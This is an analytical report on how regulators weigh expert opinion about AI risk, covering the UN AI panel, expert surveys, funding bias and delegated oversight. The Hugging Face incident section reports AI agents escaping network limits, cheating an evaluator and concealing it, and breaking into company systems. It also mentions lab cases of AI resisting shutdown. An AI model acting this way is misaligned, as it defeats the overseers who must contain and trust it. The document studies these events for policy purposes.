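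The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its members first met. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It pointed out that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. It also described a version of the evidence dilemma, in which the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late to use.

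The panel is mandated to document both consensus and disagreement, but its report says only that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member necessarily endorses every point. Readers cannot tell whether 39 members accepted a given sentence or 25 did. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for obscuring its disagreements. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and adopt calibrated terms like the IPCC's. They also noted that the report warns against developers' assessments of their own models but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Dignum served on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she does not oppose the idea of one.

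Agreed wording can contain a judgement that nobody debated openly. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the definition of AI in the panel's report with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who set the objectives. Salvaggio thinks this hides the developers' responsibility. The change probably matters little for a survey of the science, but a law that copied the definition might leave it unclear who is responsible for a system.

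The gaps in procedure date from the panel's founding, when, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had offered a more precise design, in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and would approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Such a vote would at least show how much support a report had, though the council could also rewrite the report's language.

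| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Scientists whom a bureau selects from nominees | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Pace | Six to seven years per cycle | About yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
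| Disagreement | Calibrated terms, competing interpretations, recorded objections | Writers should say where and why experts disagree | July report gives no threshold for consensus |

The two AI bodies are not independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. Both bodies draw on much of the same research. If their reports reach the same conclusion, a regulator should treat the second as only limited confirmation of the first.

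### The Hugging Face incident

The UN panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, and these get less scientific scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The first brief was about an event only weeks earlier.

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity work. The agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel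 on AI published on 21 September. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and earlier research.

The panel used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel concluded that halting the agents this time did not show that humans would keep control of more capable ones, and that greater ability can help such agents find loopholes and conceal what they do.

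The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviewed methods governments could consider from aviation, nuclear power and other fields, but made no recommendations.

The incident gave the panel real-world evidence to cite. In July the panel had illustrated the danger with laboratory studies in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and sceptics could answer that such experiments were artificial. By late September that objection was much weaker, and 40 experts from every region had endorsed a finding about the incident. However, the change in what the panel was willing to say does not measure how many researchers outside it changed their minds.

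Some experts drew a different lesson. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In its account, a harmful shortcut is the logical route for an agent when a company gives it a fixed goal, blocks the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson objected that some of the panel's passages seemed to give the agents motives, such as a willingness to make a "sacrifice" for other agents. They said the agents' written reasoning is only plausible text and should not count as evidence of intentions. They would hold the company liable without relying on a disputed account of catastrophe.

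The two sides agree on more than the article's title suggests. The panel, like its critics, said the immediate lesson was a failure of basic cybersecurity. Unlike them, it thinks better security would leave a second problem, because current training methods can produce agents with goals nobody intended. A regulator could act on the point of agreement at once by checking how developers contain the agents they test. To decide whether to demand changes in training as well, it would need to know whether agents behave this way even when legitimate routes to the goal are open. Researchers can test that, and the answer would be more useful than further argument about whether to call the behaviour a motive.

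### What surveys measure

Surveys of individual experts can reveal disagreement that a scientific body's joint report hides, because the report includes only what its members can agree to say. Surveys can also show that researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 researchers in language technology for their own opinions and for their guesses about everyone else's. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average the respondents guessed that 47 per cent would. A regulator that had relied on a few experts' impressions of the consensus would have greatly overestimated support for this view.

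The longest-running surveys about AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. In 2016 it wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered (21 per cent). In 2022 it got 738 answers (17 per cent). In 2023 it expanded the survey to six venues and got 2,778 answers (15 per cent). In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

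Despite that stability, the answers depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group gave a median of 10 per cent for the same outcome resulting from a human inability to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so its probability cannot be higher. No individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

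The effect was even larger in the forecasts of progress. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. A survey that is a few years old is therefore weak evidence of what the field thinks now, and all three surveys came before the agents of 2026.

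Low response rates add another uncertainty. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose the figure is 40 per cent and 15 per cent of those invited replied. If none of the people who didn't reply share this view, only 6 per cent of everyone invited holds it (0.15 × 0.40). If all of them do, the figure is 91 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much a survey depends on the assumption that people who reply resemble people who don't. Researchers worried about AI might be keener to answer, or less keen because they are tired of the subject.

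Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why they disagree about AI risk. Field asked them about arguments for and against concern, and how familiar they were with the ideas involved. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

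People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the survey would find a link between reading and worry even if reading changed nobody's mind. Some of the unconcerned might worry more if they read more, but the survey doesn't establish this, and its sample is small. The survey does give a regulator a useful question to ask any expert who dismisses a risk, namely whether they can state the argument for taking it seriously.

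In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people every month for three years, so that a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change of mind than a change of sample. The panel began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. About 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Many of the questions have answers that anyone will be able to check within a few years, which creates the track records that AI experts mostly lack.

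For one early question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and forecast what share of the panel would eventually say that each fitted best. The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose rapid progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists did not differ systematically in their forecasts. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. Bengio and colleagues used the institute's forecasts in the 2026 safety report, a synthesis that regulators read.

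### Who counts as an expert

The professions on the institute's panel may give similar forecasts of progress, but estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary enormously depending on which experts are asked. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long worried about AI, surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk and received 44 responses. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters spent months predicting and debating threats to humanity. The table compares the results of both with those of the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

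| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, 2021 | The future loses much of its value because AI systems do not do what people intended | 30% |
| Authors of machine-learning research, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of human power | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
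| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The first row differs from the others partly because the questions differ. Extinction by 2100 is a much narrower event than a future that loses much of its value. But different questions cannot explain the gap between the last two rows, where the AI specialists gave a figure eight times as high as the superforecasters' for the same event.

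Each group has relevant expertise, but there are also reasons to doubt its judgment. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work but may never have studied how those systems could cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters have proven skill, but on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

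Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. But participants who were more accurate on such near-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-term danger. A regulator can use this record to decide whom to believe about next year's models, but it is little help in judging the long-term estimates in the table.

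Discussion does not reliably bring the groups closer together either. In a later project, the same institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent about eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent among the concerned and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. They were much closer on the chance of extremely bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the concerned put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. So a large part of their dispute was about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

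This gap also explains why an event like the Hugging Face break-in can change opinions without creating a consensus. If both groups thought such an event was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, it should double everyone's odds. The concerned would go from 20 per cent to 33, and the sceptics from 0.12 per cent to 0.24. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, but they would be further apart in percentage points. Evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the first world as in the second to bring the sceptics up to 20 per cent. Critics who blame careless security would reject even the factor of two, because careless companies suffer break-ins in either world.

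### Whether a field can agree too quickly

News of the break-in reached the whole field within weeks, and so did the UN panel's reading of it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used computer models to study whether such fast communication helps scientists find the truth. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he adapted a model from economics that works like this:

1. A group of scientists has two methods to choose from, for example two medical treatments. They know that the old one works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but they don't know that.
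2. Each scientist starts with a random opinion and uses whichever treatment seems better at the moment.
3. After each round, the scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and they update their opinions by the rules of probability.
4. The rounds continue until everyone has settled on the new treatment or everyone has given it up.

Only trials of the new treatment provide information. If a run of unlucky results persuades everyone to return to the old one, nobody runs the trials that could correct the mistake, and the group stays wrong forever.

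Zollman compared groups in which every scientist saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups settled on an answer faster and were wrong more often. In a ring, an unlucky result discourages only the neighbours at first, and scientists further away keep testing the new treatment long enough for its advantage to show. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied this to the stomach-ulcer case, in which one widely read paper kept most researchers from testing the bacterial theory for decades. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists could protect a group in the same way as poor communication, but groups with both kept testing inferior methods for far too long.

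To test how far the result holds, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the number of scientists, the number of trials in each study and the difference between the two treatments (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Poorly connected groups were more reliable only in a narrow range of cases, where the group was small, the studies were small and the treatments were hard to tell apart. In other cases, well-connected groups were about as reliable and faster. The result therefore gives regulators little reason to want researchers to share less in general.

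In Zollman's basic case, the new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time and each study has 1,000 trials. Such a study will favour the better treatment only about 51 per cent of the time and the worse one about 46 per cent, with a tie in the rest. This is hardly better than a coin toss, so an early string of misleading studies is quite likely. If the new treatment worked 55 per cent of the time, a study of the same size would favour it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and a connected group would have almost no chance of being misled.

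Many questions about a frontier model are of the easier kind. If a model can carry out a certain attack when testers remove its safeguards and give it good tools, a well-designed test will usually reveal this, and everyone benefits from hearing the result quickly. The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to estimate. Few teams have the access to study it, and each result is only weakly informative. Zollman's effect appears under these conditions. Models of this effect leave out money, reputation and secrecy, among other things, so they cannot show that AI research is making this mistake. But they do give regulators a reason to check whether anyone is still testing the less popular view. A regulator can keep results public and pay a few teams to continue testing that view, which preserves the variety Zollman found useful without slowing other teams down.

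## How developers' employees and money shape expert opinion

A regulator that pays a few teams to test the less popular view has to compete with much richer funders. The companies that sell frontier models also employ many of the people who study them and fund some of the rest. Suppose six of the nine specialists on the regulator's panel have worked for a developer or taken its grants. The money may have changed what they believe. Or it may have changed no one's beliefs but helped determine which specialists had the time, data and reputation to reach the panel. A regulator that looks only for corrupted individuals will miss the second possibility.

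### Salaries and grants

Companies hire a large share of the people who could judge a developer's tests. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. Whether their salaries then change their opinions is mostly conjecture. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, industry staff gave much the same forecasts of AI progress as other experts. But those forecasts didn't put their money at risk, whereas finding their employer's new model unsafe could delay a product and lower the value of their shares.

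Researchers have measured grants better than they have measured the effects of salaries. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto for evidence of money from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For over 40 per cent of the professors, they couldn't find enough information to tell whether they had received any. Their headline percentages exclude these professors, so the last column of the table shows how far the true share could be from the headline figure.

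| Professors and type of tie | Share of those with known funding | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All, direct grant or award | 52% | 29–73% |
| All, any financial tie | 84% | 47–91% |
| Those who had published on AI ethics, direct grant or award | 58% | 39–71% |
| Those who had published on AI ethics, any financial tie | 97% | 65–98% |

"Any financial tie" includes a student internship or a doctoral fellowship from decades ago. The 97 per cent figure is based on only 33 people, and Hiscott (2025) repeated it in *Smokescreen* without saying that it left out everyone whose funding was unknown. Even the lowest figures are high enough to matter to a regulator choosing a panel. They don't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academics.

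Gnewuch and Ruas examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the share acknowledging company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are a lower bound because they count only funding that authors acknowledged. Governments and non-profits funded about half of the papers between 2018 and 2022. But 12 per cent of the company-funded papers became highly cited in that period, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Companies may pay for better work, or they may pay for work that other researchers need to use the companies' tools. Either way, a regulator that picks experts by citation count will pick more company-funded researchers.

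Company research is especially prominent in AI safety. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies contributed to about a third of the papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with risks in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice.

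Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for this gap, but few of the university papers (6 per cent) dealt with those risks either. Something besides the profit motive must be keeping researchers away, and lack of data is a likely cause.

### What sponsorship does to results

To find out whether money changes findings, researchers need many similar studies with declared funding, which medicine has. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if 60 per cent of other trials reported this, about 76 per cent of sponsored trials would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers found no clear difference in harmful side effects,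 but they had only four papers on that question and rated the evidence very low in quality. This gap matters to anyone applying the results to safety claims.

The reviewers also found that the sponsored trials were not badly run by the standard measures. They were more often properly blinded, meaning that patients or doctors did not know who was receiving the treatment. But their written conclusions matched the results less often. A regulator that inspected only the methods would therefore have missed the bias. Part of the difference between sponsored and other trials may be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of products that already look promising. Another part may come from choices that no checklist covers, such as testing a new drug against a weak rival.

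Reviews of the research can have the same problem. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews with sweetener-industry sponsors reached favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors, although the two groups scored about equally on risk of bias. Four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. Still, regulators often read a review instead of the studies behind it, so even a small bias in reviews could do a lot of damage.

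AI safety tests differ too much from one another for anyone to calculate a figure like 1.27 for them yet. The drug trials give a regulator reason to expect some bias in developers' own tests, but not to assume it will be the same size.

### How funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so suppressing them seemed a reasonable way to save lives. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. They may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

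Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that corrupt researchers were not the main cause. Cardiologists had honestly disagreed about how to test the drugs. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who counted irregular heartbeats. Morganroth had held his views before any company paid him. With the companies' money, these researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the American drug regulator's advisory panels, and their method became standard. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

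To check whether this process could work with completely incorruptible scientists, Holman and Bruner built a computer model, adapting Zollman's:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent of the time with it, so the drug is harmful.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different method of measuring success. Some methods make the drug look better than it is and others make it look worse.
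3. As in Zollman's model, every researcher tests whichever option seems better and learns from the shared results. But some can run more trials than others.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs many trials.
5. A company gives extra trials to anyone whose method already flatters the drug by more than a set amount. The money never changes a researcher's method or beliefs.

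Even modest funding made the field much less likely to settle on the truth, because the funded researchers produced more of the evidence and trained more of the next generation. Suppose five of the 20 researchers are funded to run 100 trials per round on top of their usual 75, and then an unfunded colleague retires. The five are 26 per cent of those who remain, but they have a 45 per cent chance of passing their method on to the replacement. Each replacement who copies them shifts the field further towards that method. The effect disappears if everyone starts with the same method, because the company then cannot favour a method by choosing whom to fund.

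Something similar could happen with tests of frontier models. One group of honest researchers might rely on quick automated tests, while another spends months attacking a model with expert help. If developers fund the quick tests, those tests will become the field's standard without anyone weakening a finding. When the regulator asks its nine specialists whether the developer's tests were adequate, the specialists will sincerely say yes. The two employees who complain about missing tools would then be disagreeing with the whole field about what makes a good test.

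No study has shown this happening in AI safety, but research on social media, a neighbouring field, shows some of the signs. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in leading scientific journals. Nearly half had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or joint work. A tenth of the 1,210 authors accounted for 79 per cent of this support. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves spread information. Companies may favour research that directs attention to users' choices, but it could also be that researchers on some topics are more likely to seek company partners.

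Philanthropic money can also shape expert opinion through selection. A foundation that funds only research on catastrophic risk will enlarge the part of the field that takes such risk seriously, even if every grant goes to an honest researcher. A regulator should therefore ask the same questions about philanthropic money as about developers' money.

### Who has the data, and who decides what to publish

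University researchers can study a released model by sending it prompts, but they usually can't see what millions of customers ask it, how often its safeguards fail, or what the developer's own tests found. Strauss and colleagues describe partnerships that give researchers a little more access, but in which the company often sets tight limits and requires its approval before publication. Abdalla and Abdalla observed that academics who want to do critical work on protected systems may have to accept a conflict of interest to get any access.

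Developers also decide what their researchers publish. In 2020, leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft corrected the problems but never published a report on their causes. These cases show that companies sometimes withhold or shape findings, but outsiders can only guess how often, because they can't count unpublished results.

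### How true results can mislead a regulator

A developer can mislead without falsifying anything. From 1954, American tobacco companies ran a research committee that sent pamphlets to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, drawing attention to real studies that seemed to clear cigarettes. Historians have found it hard to separate the campaign's effect from other reasons smoking laws were slow to change. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to test whether such a campaign could work on its own.

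In Weatherall and colleagues' model, as in Zollman's, scientists compare an old method that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers, who start out doubting the new method, run no tests, and update rationally on what they hear from some of the scientists. They also added a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only the ones that favour the old method. All of these results are genuine. In many runs the scientists correctly concluded that the new method was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that the old one was.

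Suppose there are 20 scientists, the new method works 55 per cent of the time, and each study has ten trials. By chance, 26 per cent of studies will favour the old method, so once all the scientists are testing the new one, the propagandist has about five misleading studies to share per round. In a typical round, these divide the odds a policymaker gives to the new method being better by about 24. Hearing directly from ten of the scientists multiplies those odds by about 7, which is too little to offset the misleading studies. Hearing from all 20 multiplies them by about 55, which is more than enough. The break-even point is about 16 scientists.

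This calculation lets the policymaker count a study twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead the policymaker.

Larger studies are a better defence. About 13 per cent of studies with 100 trials would favour the wrong method, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 trials. Adding scientists may not help if the policymaker keeps listening to the same number of them, because the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading studies to choose from.

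Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs new studies and hides the unwelcome ones. The propagandist's best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and report only the 450 or so failures. Journalists could also do harm without meaning to, because policymakers learned the truth much more slowly when journalists reported one study for each side in every round than when they reported everything.

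These results complicate Zollman's case for slow agreement, because a long argument gives a propagandist who is winning more rounds to mislead the public.

In the running example, the developer may have run 40 attack tests and sent the regulator only the 30 that its AI system passed. Each report could be accurate, and an expert panel that checked all 30 would find nothing wrong. The regulator can detect the problem only if it knows that the developer ran 40 tests. The theoretical model shows what selective sharing can do under simplified conditions, but it does not show that AI developers are doing it.

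### Who sits on the committees

Companies have the staff and money to attend years of technical meetings. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the EU AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 9 per cent came from civil society. These figures don't show who wrote which clause or whether the standards are weaker as a result, but they do mean that any agreement in the committee is largely among businesses that will have to follow the standards.

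The dispute over the UN's scientific panel on AI concerns several kinds of ties, which critics sometimes conflate. Governments negotiating the panel disagreed about how independent of governments it should be, but most agreed that it had to be independent of large technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that four of the panel's 40 members nevertheless have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Their employers can promote or dismiss them, and the panel assesses those companies' products. The four can't outvote the other 36, but without a published threshold for consensus, outsiders can't tell whether four objections are enough to soften the panel's wording.

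In September 2026, Ahmed reported in the British newspaper Byline Times (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, 2026) that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the investigation. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN says their duty to disclose interests safeguards the panel's impartiality. In July, Tucker and colleagues had criticised the panel's report for including none of the members' declarations. The report listed the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or the conditions attached. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

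A link to a company through a donor is usually weaker than a job there, because the donor may have no say in a grantee's work and the company may have no say in the donor's grants. Such links are also hard to avoid. The Omidyar Network, whose money comes from the technology industry, has also given grants to the outlet that published Tucker's criticism and to the project behind Strauss's study of company research. If a shared donor were enough to discredit a source, it would discredit both the panel and its critics. The useful questions are how much of a member's income or budget depends on the donor, whether the donor can end the support at will, and what conclusion the donor would prefer.

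Donors and employers may prefer different conclusions. A technology company would usually like a panel to play down the dangers of its products, while a donor worried about catastrophe might like the panel to stress them. Four days before the Byline Times story, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) criticised both OpenAI's security and the industry's current training methods. This counts against a simple bias in favour of the companies, but it doesn't address another of Tucker's concerns, that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members.

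### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, the law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules, while the manufacturer still pays and manages them. The system exists because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

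The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger it again and again. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS and were too little involved in the work to judge Boeing's assessment independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own employees who acted for the FAA.

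A committee of the US House of Representatives went further in its final report of September 2020, blaming Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

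Another group of experts, appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, reached a milder conclusion in January 2020, that delegation was sound and the FAA should keep it. These findings are compatible, because a system can work for thousands of routine decisions and fail on one important new feature. Direct assessment by the FAA would not have guaranteed a better result. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

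Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The Act prohibits managers from interfering with those employees' work and limits what the FAA may delegate on new safety-critical features until its own staff have reviewed them. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still influence the pay of the employees who did the FAA's work.

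Boeing employees had the crucial evidence, but it never reached the officials who needed it. The EU's small model evaluation unit would face the same problem if it relied on developers' staff, and it has far less experience with their products than the FAA had with Boeing's.

### When insiders help, and when interest exaggerates danger

Banning everyone with industry ties would exclude the people with the best knowledge. In the running example, only the two employees know how much time the testers had. Insiders have also given some of the loudest warnings. In early 2026, former Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma wrote in an open letter that "the world is in peril", and former OpenAI researcher Zoe Hitzig criticised OpenAI's strategy (Euronews, 2026).

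A biased expert's opinion can still be strong evidence when it goes against the bias. Suppose a developer's employee approves 95 per cent of safe models but also 60 per cent of dangerous ones. The employee's approval multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only about 1.6. A refusal multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 8, because the employee refuses to approve 40 per cent of dangerous models but only 5 per cent of safe ones. A regulator that gave all of this employee's opinions half weight would therefore discount the refusals, which are the most useful ones.

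A company's warnings about AI sometimes serve its own interests. Hiscott describes a cynical reading in which company leaders exaggerate AI's dangers to present themselves as the only people who can manage them, and regulators then depend on their guidance. Warnings can also advertise how powerful a product is, or support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Any estimate of how often companies act on such motives is conjecture, and a warning that serves a company's interests can still be true.

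The regulator can ask what a person or company gives up by issuing a warning. A chief executive risks very little by making a speech about extinction, but a developer that delays its own release because a test went badly gives up revenue, which makes the test result more believable.

### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it is weak by itself. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests in the journals Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, 42 per cent had ties that the journals' rules covered. About a third of the articles with academic editors had an editor with such ties, which were not disclosed in any of the published articles. The true numbers are probably higher, because public records showed only 14 per cent of the company-funded years listed on editors' CVs.

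AI policy has had similar lapses. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which called for strong evidence before far-reaching regulation, didn't list company affiliations for five of its 17 authors, according to Casper and colleagues. One of the five was a vice-president at Meta. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't give details.

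A regulator can improve on this by checking declarations and publishing them, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. But disclosure does not prevent industrial selection. The cardiologists who counted heartbeats could have declared every payment and still sincerely held the same mistaken view.

Recusal works well when a panel member has a clear conflict of interest in a particular decision. A member who works for the developer in the running example should not vote on its model, though the panel can question that person first. In the social media research, researchers with six or more articles in the leading journals almost always had company ties, so a regulator that excluded everyone with ties would lose most of the field's best-known people. It would do better to exclude current employees and people with large recent grants, and to consider old internships without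 disqualifying anyone for them.

Quotas limit the votes of experts with industry ties without losing their knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each of the UN panel's working groups include at most three such experts, and that a separate council give companies' views. The limit is less strict in smaller groups. In a group of ten, three members would be 30 per cent, three times the share of the panel's members who work for large American technology companies. A quota also doesn't change the research that members read.

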